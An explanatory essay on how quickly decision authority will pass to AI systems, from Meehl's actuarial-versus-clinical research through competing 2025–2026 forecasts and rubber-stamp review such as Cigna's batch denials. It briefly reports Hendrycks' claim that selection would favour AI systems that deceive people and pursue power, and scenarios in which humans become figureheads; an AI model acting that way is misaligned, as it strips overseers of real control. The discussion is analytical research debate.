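# How quickly decision authority will be handed to AI systems

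## What handing over a decision means, and why statistical rules beat experts

Every year officials and professionals make millions of decisions that affect someone's liberty, health, job, money or safety, such as whether to parole a prisoner, admit a patient or approve a loan. These are consequential decisions, and whoever has the power to make one and have it take effect holds decision authority over it. Computer programs can now offer an answer in a great many of these cases, but how fast they will be given authority is a separate question, and one that predates computers. Researchers have compared formulas with experts since 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners for parole. The formulas have seldom done worse than the experts, yet institutions adopted them slowly and mostly as advice.

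### Three degrees of handover

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania decided parole in the late 1970s. Prison staff wrote a recommendation and a case analyst reviewed the file. An interviewer with access to both reports then met the prisoner and made a final recommendation, and the parole board decided. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners, and the board reached a final decision in 743 cases. It granted parole in 84.7% of these, and in all but one of the 743 its decision matched the interviewer's recommendation.

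Carroll and colleagues, whose 1982 study supplies these figures, followed the parolees for a year and found that three facts in the file predicted failure better than the interviewers' ratings did: the type of offence, the number of convictions, and the number of prison rules the man had broken in his last year inside. Suppose Pennsylvania had combined those facts into a score. In advisory use, the board would have read the score along with everything else and then voted. In default use, the score would have determined whether the prisoner was released unless a board member objected within, say, two weeks. Such an objection is an override, a person's departure from the machine's output in a particular case. In an unreviewed decision, the score would have triggered the release order without anyone opening the file first. The decision would still count as unreviewed even if a court might hear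 an appeal later.

Adopting a tool is therefore different from transferring authority to it. If every parole board printed the risk score at the top of the file and its members voted exactly as before, adoption would be 100% and transfer would be zero. If one board in ten released low-risk prisoners based on the score alone, without reviewing their cases, adoption would be only 10%, but each of those releases would be a transfer of authority. Surveys of how many hospitals or employers "use AI" measure adoption, not transfer.

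Transfer is harder to measure. The Pennsylvania board formally made the decisions, but they matched the interviewer's recommendation in 742 of 743 cases. If a program had written those recommendations, an observer would have recorded advisory use with an override rate of about one in 700. That rate would not have shown whether the members were deferring or had studied each file and agreed. For cases like this, economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome.

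### Meehl's question

The case for handing over decision authority rests largely on a comparison that Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the actuarial method with clinical judgment. The actuarial method predicts the outcome of a case by applying a fixed rule fitted to past outcomes, such as forecasting whether someone will violate parole from how often people with the same record did. In clinical judgment, an expert weighs the facts mentally, without a fixed rule. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl deliberately left this second definition loose, since it has to cover whatever goes on in a specialist's mind. Not every mechanical rule is actuarial. For example, a tax office that grants a credit to everyone below a set income follows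 a mechanical rule that was not fitted to outcomes.

Meehl's contrast concerns how facts are combined, and the facts themselves can be highly subjective. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Several of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right about 90% and the psychiatric staff about 52%. The psychiatrists' impressions were evidently useful, but the psychiatrists were worse than simple arithmetic at combining them.

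Three conditions limit the question. First, the outcome must come from a short list, such as whether or not someone violates parole. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Second, both sides must have the same information. Third, both are scored on their average over many cases, so a brilliant call counts no more than any other correct one. Dawes and his co-authors add a rule from the same book that the formula must be tested on cases other than the ones used to derive it, or be checked by some equivalent safeguard, because a formula can fit chance patterns in its own sample.

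Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes his warnings that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things (success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis) and that readers knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. In one of his examples, a clerk at Minnesota in 1939 predicted the grades of 162 freshmen from two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had both numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For women, the two methods did about equally well, with correlations of .70 and .69 between forecast and grade. For men, the correlation was .45 for the clerk and .35 for the counsellors.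 Meehl did not count this difference as significant in 1954, but Grove and Meehl did in 1996.

### How large the advantage is

William Grove and his colleagues later gathered every study they could find, published in English since the 1920s, that compared human predictions about health or behaviour with mechanical ones. The final set had 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from jaundice to bankruptcy to football results. They excluded studies in which the human and mechanical predictions were about different people, and comparisons in which only the experts could decline to predict the hard cases. They kept studies in which the expert had more information than the formula. Most of the studies were of this kind, which favoured the experts.

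Grove and Meehl count 64 studies in which the formula did better, 64 in which the two were roughly level and 8 in which the expert did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, gives the shares as 46%, 48% and just under 6%, according to Recht. A method counted as better only if its lead was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. Recht puts the required lead at about five percentage points, but that is right only where hit rates are near 90%, because the scale Grove used stretches differences towards 0% and 100%. The eight studies in which the expert did better had no subject or profession in common. Neither the experts' experience nor their years of training made any real difference to the result.

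A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners only. Of the 48 comparisons in its most stringent sample, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% found the two about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. On average, the statistical method was 13% more accurate. The two meta-analyses must share many studies, so the second serves more as a check on the first one's count than as new evidence.

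Grove and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%, which gives any one practitioner little reason to change. Someone who judges fifty cases a year and gets thirty right would get thirty-three right with the formula, but she wouldn't notice the improvement because chance alone moves her total by three or four from year to year. At the same rates, a state with 10,000 hearings a year would get 600 more right. It might also save money. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision by case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Because of this difference in cost, Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula. This is a good argument for whoever pays for the decisions, but that is often not the person who would have to give up making them.

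In some fields, experts and formulas both predict poorly. About a quarter of the Pennsylvania parolees failed within the year, and the best correlation between any of the interviewers' ratings and any outcome was .06. The three-fact formula reached .22. This comparison may overstate the formula's advantage, because the board had already refused parole to many of the men the interviewers liked least, and nobody could observe how those men would have behaved outside. The formula also accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes, which is a weak reason to replace the board.

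Grove and Meehl argue that letting an expert see the formula's answer and try to improve on it doesn't avoid the choice between them. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts he will do poorly, the school must still admit or reject him, and so act against one of the forecasts. Dawes and colleagues cite experiments on what happens when people can override a formula, though they concede that few existed. In one, researchers correctly told people that, between two candidates for baseball's Most Valuable Player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. In an older study of fourteen college counsellors, cited by Meehl, those who saw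 the formula's forecast also tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was borderline. But the forecast did help the weak counsellors catch up with the good ones.

If that pattern is general, advisory use captures only part of the gain, and institutions must restrict overrides to get the rest. The psychology department at the University of Oregon did so in the 1970s. Dawes had found that a formula could have eliminated 55% of the applicants its admissions committee considered and later rejected, without eliminating anyone the committee accepted. Before the department relied on the cut-off, he tested it by giving his colleagues some applicants from below the line who seemed to have special strengths, without telling them. Nobody noticed, and none of those applicants came close to admission. After that, the formula rejected applicants below the cut-off without review,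 since the committee had added nothing at that stage, and the committee went on choosing among the rest.

### Why the rule wins on average

Recht, a computer scientist, argues that Meehl's result shouldn't surprise anyone, because the scoring method nearly guarantees it. His argument takes a few lines of algebra.

Give each prisoner a forecast *p*, the probability that he will violate parole. Let *y* be 1 if he does and 0 if he does not. Fix a scoring rule in advance. A common one is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where lower is better, and a forecaster's result is the average score over everyone. Under Meehl's conditions a forecast may depend only on the record, so people with identical records get identical forecasts. It is then possible to add up the scores record by record instead of person by person. In a group where a share *q* of the people violated parole, the forecast *p* has an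 average score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecast does not affect the last term, and the term before it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast for each group is therefore that group's own rate of violation. A different scoring rule changes the formula, but the best forecast still depends only on *q* and the rule. Nobody knows *q* in advance, but the rate among similar people in the past is the natural estimate, and it is a good one as long as new cases resemble old ones. Choosing the measure of success determines the best procedure, which Recht calls "metrical determinism."

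In this small invented example, calls are scored only as right or wrong, so the best call for each group is its more common outcome. The last column shows an expert who starts from those calls but reverses twenty in each group on hunches that carry no information.

| Record | Parolees | Violated | Rule's call | Correct, rule | Correct, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier convictions | 100 | 20 | Will succeed | 80 | 68 |
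| Several earlier convictions | 100 | 60 | Will violate | 60 | 56 |
| Both groups | 200 | 80 | | 140 (70%) | 124 (62%) |

The rule is wrong about sixty people, and the expert will remember the mistakes she corrected, but she still loses eight points.

The algebra covers only forecasters who use nothing beyond the record. It doesn't show that an expert with extra information must lose to a statistical rule. Yet experts usually failed to beat the rules even in studies that gave them extra information, and this empirical finding needs its own explanation. Grove and Meehl think the main one is inconsistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic, and fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Every equation matched the true diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on. The equations used the clinicians'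 own weights, including the mistaken ones, but applied them the same way each time.

Many clinicians reply that an average is no guide to the unique person in front of them. Grove and Meehl answer that the odds matter even in a single case. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once should still care whether the revolver has one round in its six chambers or five.

### The broken leg

A better objection came from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the forecaster learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Each fact like this may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are so many kinds that together they could affect a fair number of cases. This is the best reason for letting a person override the formula.

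Meehl's reply, as he and Grove set it out, concerns cases in which an expert and a formula both make a yes-or-no forecast. When the two agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the expert were right in more than half of those, she would be more accurate overall. The studies show that she is not, so her departures from the formula cannot, on the whole, be improving accuracy. In the studies that found the two equally accurate, she was right in about half of the disagreements. In the table above, reversing the formula's forecast for people in the first group helps only if more than half of those she picks out go on to violate parole, and only one in five of the whole group does.

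The broken-leg example is convincing because it is almost certain that the leg is broken and that a man in a hip cast will stay home. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner can't be that sure that the change is real or that it will prevent another crime.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in this bookkeeping. Many disagreements between expert and formula come from the inconsistency that Goldberg measured rather than from special facts. There could be good overrides among a larger number of careless ones, and a ban on all overrides would then lose the good ones. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high bar for them, which amounts to default use.

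### What the result leaves open

The derivation starts from a single scoring rule, but many consequential decisions have several aims. A parole board may care about new crimes, but also about a fitting punishment, the victim's wishes and an overcrowded prison. Past data cannot determine how much of one aim to give up for another. Even with a single forecast, someone has to set the threshold for release. If releasing a man who reoffends is four times as bad as holding one who would not have, the board should release anyone whose risk is below 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same formula produces a very different prison population. In medicine, the *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors probably reflect different thresholds for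 calling a case positive, and that the better method depends on the harms and benefits of calling a case positive or negative. Whoever sets the threshold therefore keeps much of the authority, even if no person reviews individual cases.

Experts can also beat a statistical rule when they know facts that are not in the record, but this advantage has been shrinking as more of each case is recorded in a form that machines can use. Dawes and colleagues discuss exceptions, including a 1989 study in which a critical-care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive-care patients. The doctor had examined the patients, while the score used only what was on the chart. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting who would leave hospital alive. Recht observes that in 1986 Meehl could still describe machines as barely able to recognise printed characters,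 whereas language models can now process a patient's whole electronic record.

A rule also needs upkeep. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades, even though they lose their value within years as the population becomes less like the one that supplied the data. Grove and Meehl addressed this objection in 1996 by pointing out that an expert's experience also goes out of date. They recommended rechecking any formula every few years, which still requires people with the authority to change or withdraw it.

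## Two opposed forecasts: decades of delay or a quick handover

The formulas in Meehl's comparisons were cheap and usually at least as accurate as the experts, but in most institutions people kept making the decisions. Some researchers expect the same delay with AI. Others expect competition to shorten it, because once a few firms or governments let AI decide, the rest will have to follow or fall behind. Both forecasts are about AI's effects in general, so neither directly predicts when AI will decide parole cases or hospital admissions.

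### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the slow forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed economies but took decades and stayed under human control. They present this forecast as the median outcome and don't claim to be certain of it.

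They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require new laws, new norms and reorganised firms. A language model that reads patient records well is an invention, and a program that uses it to recommend admissions is an innovation. A hospital that buys the program has adopted it. Diffusion takes longer because insurers and regulators have to adjust and nursing rotas have to change, and even after that a doctor might still make every decision.

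They argue that safety limits how quickly AI can take on consequential decisions. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more road testing, which further improved the driving. But the process took over two decades because companies could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Progress on parole decisions would be slow for another reason: it takes a year or more to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends.

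Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct evidence is a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. Examples include predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used regression, a statistical technique many decades old, with a few hand-picked inputs. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were rare, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, were absent. They attribute the lag in adopting newer methods mainly to safety, since complex models can fail in ways that testing misses, as a widely used sepsis model did in hospitals.

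The survey shows how old the methods are, though, and contains little information about who decides. A score from an old regression can determine the outcome of as many cases as a score from a neural network. A less worrying possible explanation for the lag is that regression already extracts most of what a short file can predict, so an agency would gain little by replacing it.

The essay's main historical analogy is factory electrification, which it takes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saved little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they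 hired and trained. By analogy, giving a risk score to a parole board that otherwise works as before would bring little benefit. The equivalent of the new factory layout might be a system that automatically releases prisoners with low risk scores, has auditors check a sample, and lets prisoners appeal quickly. Each of those parts needs its own rules, staff and budget.

The actuarial record also supports the slow forecast. If accuracy and cost had been the main obstacles, authority would have moved within a few years of Meehl's 1954 book. It didn't, so something else was holding it back, and more accurate or cheaper AI will not remove that obstacle by itself. This is a good argument, but it depends on how much the old formulas offered. They were only modestly more accurate, and they did only one part of the job. Somebody still had to collect the facts, meet the applicant and write up the reasons,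 so an institution that adopted the formula kept most of its payroll. An AI system that does all of that would save much more, and the actuarial record doesn't show how institutions respond to a saving that large.

By late 2026 the two men had not shortened their forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) still expected the economic effects to take "a couple of decades." He had new measurements of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, showing that over about two years their accuracy rose sharply but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters for delegation because an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on seven kinds of task out of ten, and a firm could safely hand it those seven. If the agent instead failed unpredictably three times in ten on every kind of task,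 the firm could not safely hand it any of them. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings, or run without supervision.

The 2025 essay held that slow diffusion would limit AI's effects however fast the methods improved. In 2026 Narayanan made the forecast more clearly conditional, saying the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated that human and organisational change limits the pace more than AI's capabilities do. It also announced a research group that will, among other things, try to measure progress towards self-improvement.

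Some people who expect much faster progress accept part of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, predicts that rare but persistent errors will keep AI unsuitable for settings that demand high assurance until at least 2029, unless a strong form of general AI arrives first.

### The case for a quick handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The process is gradual in that it needs no sudden takeover, but it could still be faster than the adoption of actuarial methods. Competition would drive it, whereas parole boards had no competitors pushing them to adopt those methods.

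Their argument starts with a firm deciding how closely to supervise its AI. As AI gets better and faster at choosing investments, suppliers and staff, a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that gives up control, perhaps until it can't compete at all. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result, because each manager only has to see that a rival is quicker and cheaper.

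Human review becomes more of a bottleneck as the work around it speeds up. Suppose an employee needs 50 minutes to prepare a case and 10 minutes to decide it. If AI prepares the case instantly and the employee still decides, the same staff can handle six times as many cases, and improving the AI further won't raise that limit. If staff review only the one case in ten that the AI flags, the limit rises to sixty times the original number. Dropping review removes the limit. Most of the practical gain therefore comes from moving to default use, and a firm under pressure might stop there for a long time.

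Kulveit and colleagues add reasons to expect the pressure to grow. A firm can copy a good AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a good employee takes years to train. Employers must also cover minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and they argue that AI faces few equivalent costs. That is less true of consequential decisions, since rules on medical devices or discrimination can apply whether a person or an AI decides. Their point about training is harder to dismiss. An insurer that expects to automate claims has little reason to train junior claims staff, and ten years later it may have nobody able to check the system.

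They also explain why laws and public attitudes might fail to protect human decisions from the market. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and weaker rules then bring them more profit. A government funded by taxes on AI profits rather than wages also has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. The authors expect those who resist these pressures to eventually be replaced by those who don't.

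Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put the argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, with or without genes, if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and the differences affect how fast each kind spreads. AI systems fit this description because developers produce many versions, build new ones out of old ones, and keep the ones that customers and armies choose. If buyers prefer systems that get results with less supervision, such systems will spread, whatever anyone intended. Hendrycks also argues that selection would favour AI systems that deceive people and pursue power, but the forecast of a handover depends only on the earlier, less controversial claim about supervision.

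Selection can be slow, however. If firms that let AI decide start with 5% of an industry's cases, and their business grows 10% a year relative to everyone else's, they need about 31 years to reach half the market, assuming no firm ever changes its policy. At 50% a year, they need about seven. So the selection argument supports a quick handover only where the advantage is very large or where rivals copy the leaders before going out of business. The argument gives little reason to expect any change in courts or parole boards, which can't lose their cases to rivals.

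### When delegation stops paying

An invented example shows how competition and penalties interact. Two firms settle a total of 100,000 insurance claims a year, for a fee of $100 per claim. A claim costs $60 to settle if an employee reviews it and $20 if AI settles it alone. If only one firm delegates to AI, it gets 70% of the claims because customers like quick answers. Otherwise the two firms share the market equally. One in 1,000 claims settled without review goes badly wrong in a way that an employee would have caught, and the firm pays a penalty. The table shows yearly profits when that penalty is $45,000, an average of $45 per delegated claim.

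| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A: $2.00m, B: $2.00m | A: $1.20m, B: $2.45m |
| Firm A delegates | A: $2.45m, B: $1.20m | A: $1.75m, B: $1.75m |

A and B each earn more by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate and make $1.75 million each, although they would have made $2 million each if both had kept their reviewers. A firm without a rival would have kept its reviewers, because a delegated claim costs $65 including the penalty, while a reviewed one costs $60.

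The outcome depends on the penalty. The next table compares the profit from delegating with the two profits that stay fixed: $2 million if both firms keep review, and $1.2 million for a firm that keeps review when the other does not.

| Penalty per error | Profit if only one firm delegates (to that firm) | Profit if both delegate (each) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4.90m | $3.50m | Both delegate and are better off |
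| $45,000 | $2.45m | $1.75m | Both delegate and are worse off |
| $54,000 | $1.82m | $1.30m | Each does what the other does |
| $60,000 | $1.40m | $1.00m | Both keep review |

For a firm with no rival, any penalty above $40,000 is enough to preserve review. With a rival, only a penalty above $56,000 guarantees it. Between about $51,400 and $56,000, an industry could keep its reviewers for years and then lose them soon after one firm dropped its own, and neither firm would be willing to reinstate them alone.

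Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive the rule for a single organisation. A task goes to AI when the cost of using AI, including the risks of unreliability, rule-breaking and a damaged reputation, falls below the equivalent cost of using a person. In their basic model the cheaper option gets the whole task, so a small change in costs can shift all of it at once. Some of their results assume that switching is almost free, and the electrification example counts against that assumption.

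Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the competition argument is, in effect, to raise the penalty for neglecting safety. They point out that companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation all competed by cutting safety, because they could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. This ended when regulation made the companies pay. They add that self-driving car firms with poor safety records have done worse commercially. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media has not followed this pattern, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

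In many consequential decisions, as on social media, errors are hard to detect. A car crash is obvious, but a prisoner whom the system wrongly keeps in prison never gets the chance to prove it wrong, and a rejected job applicant rarely finds out how well she would have done. The firm or agency then pays only for the errors that somebody can detect. If it pays for one in three, a $60,000 penalty averages $20,000 per error, and the firms in the example delegate.

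Better AI also weakens the penalty's effect. If the additional error rate falls from one claim in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the penalty needed to guarantee review rises from $56,000 to $560,000. If the AI makes fewer errors than the employee, a penalty that treats both alike encourages delegation. Most of the formulas in Meehl's comparisons already made fewer errors than the people they were compared with, or came close to doing so. Since a neutral penalty can't have kept people in charge in those cases, the reason may have been a lack of competition or a special legal or social penalty for mistakes made by a formula.

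### Whether the people in charge would stop the race

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves. They are few enough to negotiate, and governments can regulate companies. If developers have solved alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people want, these leaders would have honest AI advisers warning them of the danger. They would also choose repeatedly whether to compete or cooperate, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

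In the insurance example, repetition can sustain an agreement to keep review if rivals detect cheating soon enough. With a penalty of $45,000, a firm that breaks the agreement gains $0.45 million in the first year, then loses $0.25 million a year if its rival retaliates for good. Keeping the agreement is more profitable as long as the firm values next year's profit at 64% or more of this year's, which most firms easily do. But this assumes that the rival notices within a year. If the cheating stays hidden for five years, the threshold rises to about 92%, and a firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year would cheat. Such agreements therefore depend on someone being able to verify that employees are reviewing the cases.

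Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and ran into the same difficulty. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. A government would need to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI before trusting it to keep a promise, but the other country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets. He found this scenario coherent but unlikely.

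In a comment on Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit replied that formal power often stops being real power. For example, much of British government happens in the name of the King, who has little say in it. In Kulveit's view, the people nominally in charge of states and large companies mostly serve the institution, so AI that is loyal to the institution could leave them as figureheads. Another commenter objected that English kings gave up their powers after a civil war, an execution and a deposition, rather than through gradual drift. That is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's more general point that an office can keep its title after losing control.

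For decisions about individuals, the best reply to Davidson is that the people at the top give up very little when they delegate. An insurance executive who automates claims takes authority away from the claims staff and keeps her own. Her self-interest might keep board decisions in human hands, but it won't do the same for a case worker's decisions. Davidson doesn't claim it will. He expects people eventually to do almost none of the work or the decision-making, and he thinks this would be good if the AI is aligned. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects the handover, but he disagrees with them about who will hold power afterwards.

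### Other replies from 2026

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) criticizes the slow forecast but makes a similar concession. It rejects the comparison with electricity because earlier technologies helped people think, while AI can do the thinking. Search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, would be closer precedents. Yet the paper allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", and argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals nothing about the technology. Those institutions still determine when authority will move to AI systems.

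The same critic uses chess to attack the idea that a person with AI will always beat AI alone. After Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he argued for years that a human and a machine together were the strongest player. By about 2013 the human no longer contributed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed counts. They think that in fields such as election forecasting, much of the error is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the limit. Even if they are right, this gives human decision-makers little protection, because a tie in accuracy still favours whichever is cheaper, as it did with Meehl's formulas.

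The blogger theahura, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), thinks the disagreement comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. That may be true of jobs in general, but ability alone doesn't settle whether AI will be given authority. Formulas could predict parole violations as well as experts long before anyone let the formulas decide. On the other side, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even human-level AI would not produce a bureaucracy without people.

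Forecasters who disagree about the technology can disagree less about its consequences than they appear to. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both consider the chance high enough to need a serious plan, though Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about 14 years away.

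### The facts that divide the two forecasts

Neither camp expects people to keep checking every case. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a rule requiring human approval of each AI decision usually turns the person into "a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They want audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs instead, and they count these as human control. In the future they forecast, AI systems could therefore make a great many decisions without review, while people set the rules and watch the results.

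Part of the dispute between the camps can be checked against the historical record. If accuracy drives adoption, fields where formulas clearly beat experts should have handed over decisions sooner than fields where the two were equally accurate. If they did not, better AI alone is a weak reason to expect a change, and how much is saved, or who receives the saving, may matter more.

If the competition argument is right, authority should also have moved much earlier in finance, because lenders and trading firms can lose business to a faster rival, while courts and parole boards can't. It should have moved despite rules meant to prevent it. If regulated industries kept human review for decades under strong commercial pressure, then penalties can keep authority with humans. But Kulveit and colleagues have the better account of what barriers do if people in those industries still signed decisions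 without reviewing them.

The old record can't show whether general-purpose AI resembles the earlier tools. A regression needed a separate study for every decision, and people still did the rest of the work. A language model can read the file, question the applicant and draft the reasons for a refusal. Narayanan himself expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely, leaving them the ones that nobody can define in advance (interview quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*). Deciding whether to release a prisoner looks like a precisely specified task if the only aim is to prevent new crimes, but much less so when the board's other aims count too.

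## The view that authority moves while people keep signing

Both forecasts assume that at some point somebody gives a decision to AI. A third view is that this may never happen, because authority can move while the person who formally decides keeps signing. Tony Bader's *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter reviewing an AI-produced shortlist. She approves the final choice, but the system has already ranked the candidates, filtered the evidence and set a default. If she approves nearly every time, the system is in effect making the decisions, although no rule has changed. A forecast based on formal handovers would then date the change too late or miss it.

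### Why whoever holds the information decides

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how a boss can keep the right to decide (formal authority) and still lose effective control (real authority). In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. The boss finds out which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A boss who knows the projects picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, she approves whatever he proposes, since a blind choice of her own could be a disaster. His proposal suits her imperfectly and is worth *αB* on average, where *α* is between 0 and 1. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

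*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, although she could overrule him in all of them.

The same expression gives the value to her of informing herself, which is *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit for a small increase in *E*. If *e* and *α* are both 0.9, that is 0.19*B*. If both rise to 0.99, it falls to about 0.02*B*. Improving the adviser from good to excellent therefore removes about nine-tenths of the reason to check him. Overload, urgent deadlines and many subordinates also reduce checking, because they make it harder. Even a diligent boss, if she is busy and has a good adviser, is right to approve most of what he proposes.

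Aghion and Tirole give two main reasons for handing a subordinate formal authority as well. He works harder if nobody can overrule him, and the job becomes more attractive to him. Neither applies to a computer program, so on their theory an institution has little reason to sign authority away to AI and can keep its right to intervene but stop using it. Removing the reviewer would still save her salary, but the saving is small if she spends only a few seconds on each case.

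The party with real authority may also be outside the institution. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to managers who use commercial language models. The managers sign off on decisions and stay accountable for them, but the model proposes the options, and the vendor's training limits how far the model's recommendations can change to suit the buyer's priorities.

### A reviewer's day

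Suppose a benefits officer needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and has seven hours a day for reading, enough for 21 files. An AI system recommends a decision in every case and is wrong in 5% of them. She reads as many randomly chosen files as she can and catches every error in those. She approves the AI's recommendations in the rest without reading the files.

| Cases a day | Average time per case | Share she can read | Wrong recommendations | Errors she catches | Errors she signs |
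|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 minutes | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 7 minutes | 35% | 3 | about 1 | about 2 |
| 300 | 84 seconds | 7% | 15 | about 1 | about 14 |
| 1,000 | 25 seconds | 2% | 50 | about 1 | about 49 |

She works equally hard in every row and finds about one error a day in each. Her job title and the law also stay the same. Only her caseload changes, and a manager can raise that without a change in the law, so this kind of handover could happen much faster than a formal one.

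She would catch more errors if the system flagged the cases it was unsure of. If the 21 files flagged out of 300 a day contained two-thirds of the errors, she would catch ten of the fifteen. But the system would then be choosing which cases a person reads, and its mistakes in the cases it was confident about would all go through.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The clearest real example involves a much simpler program, PxDx, which the American health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade when ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on it in 2023. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the program marked it for denial and passed it to a company doctor, since many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches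 without opening the patients' files, and one described signing 50 in ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had spent even five minutes on each, she would have needed about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

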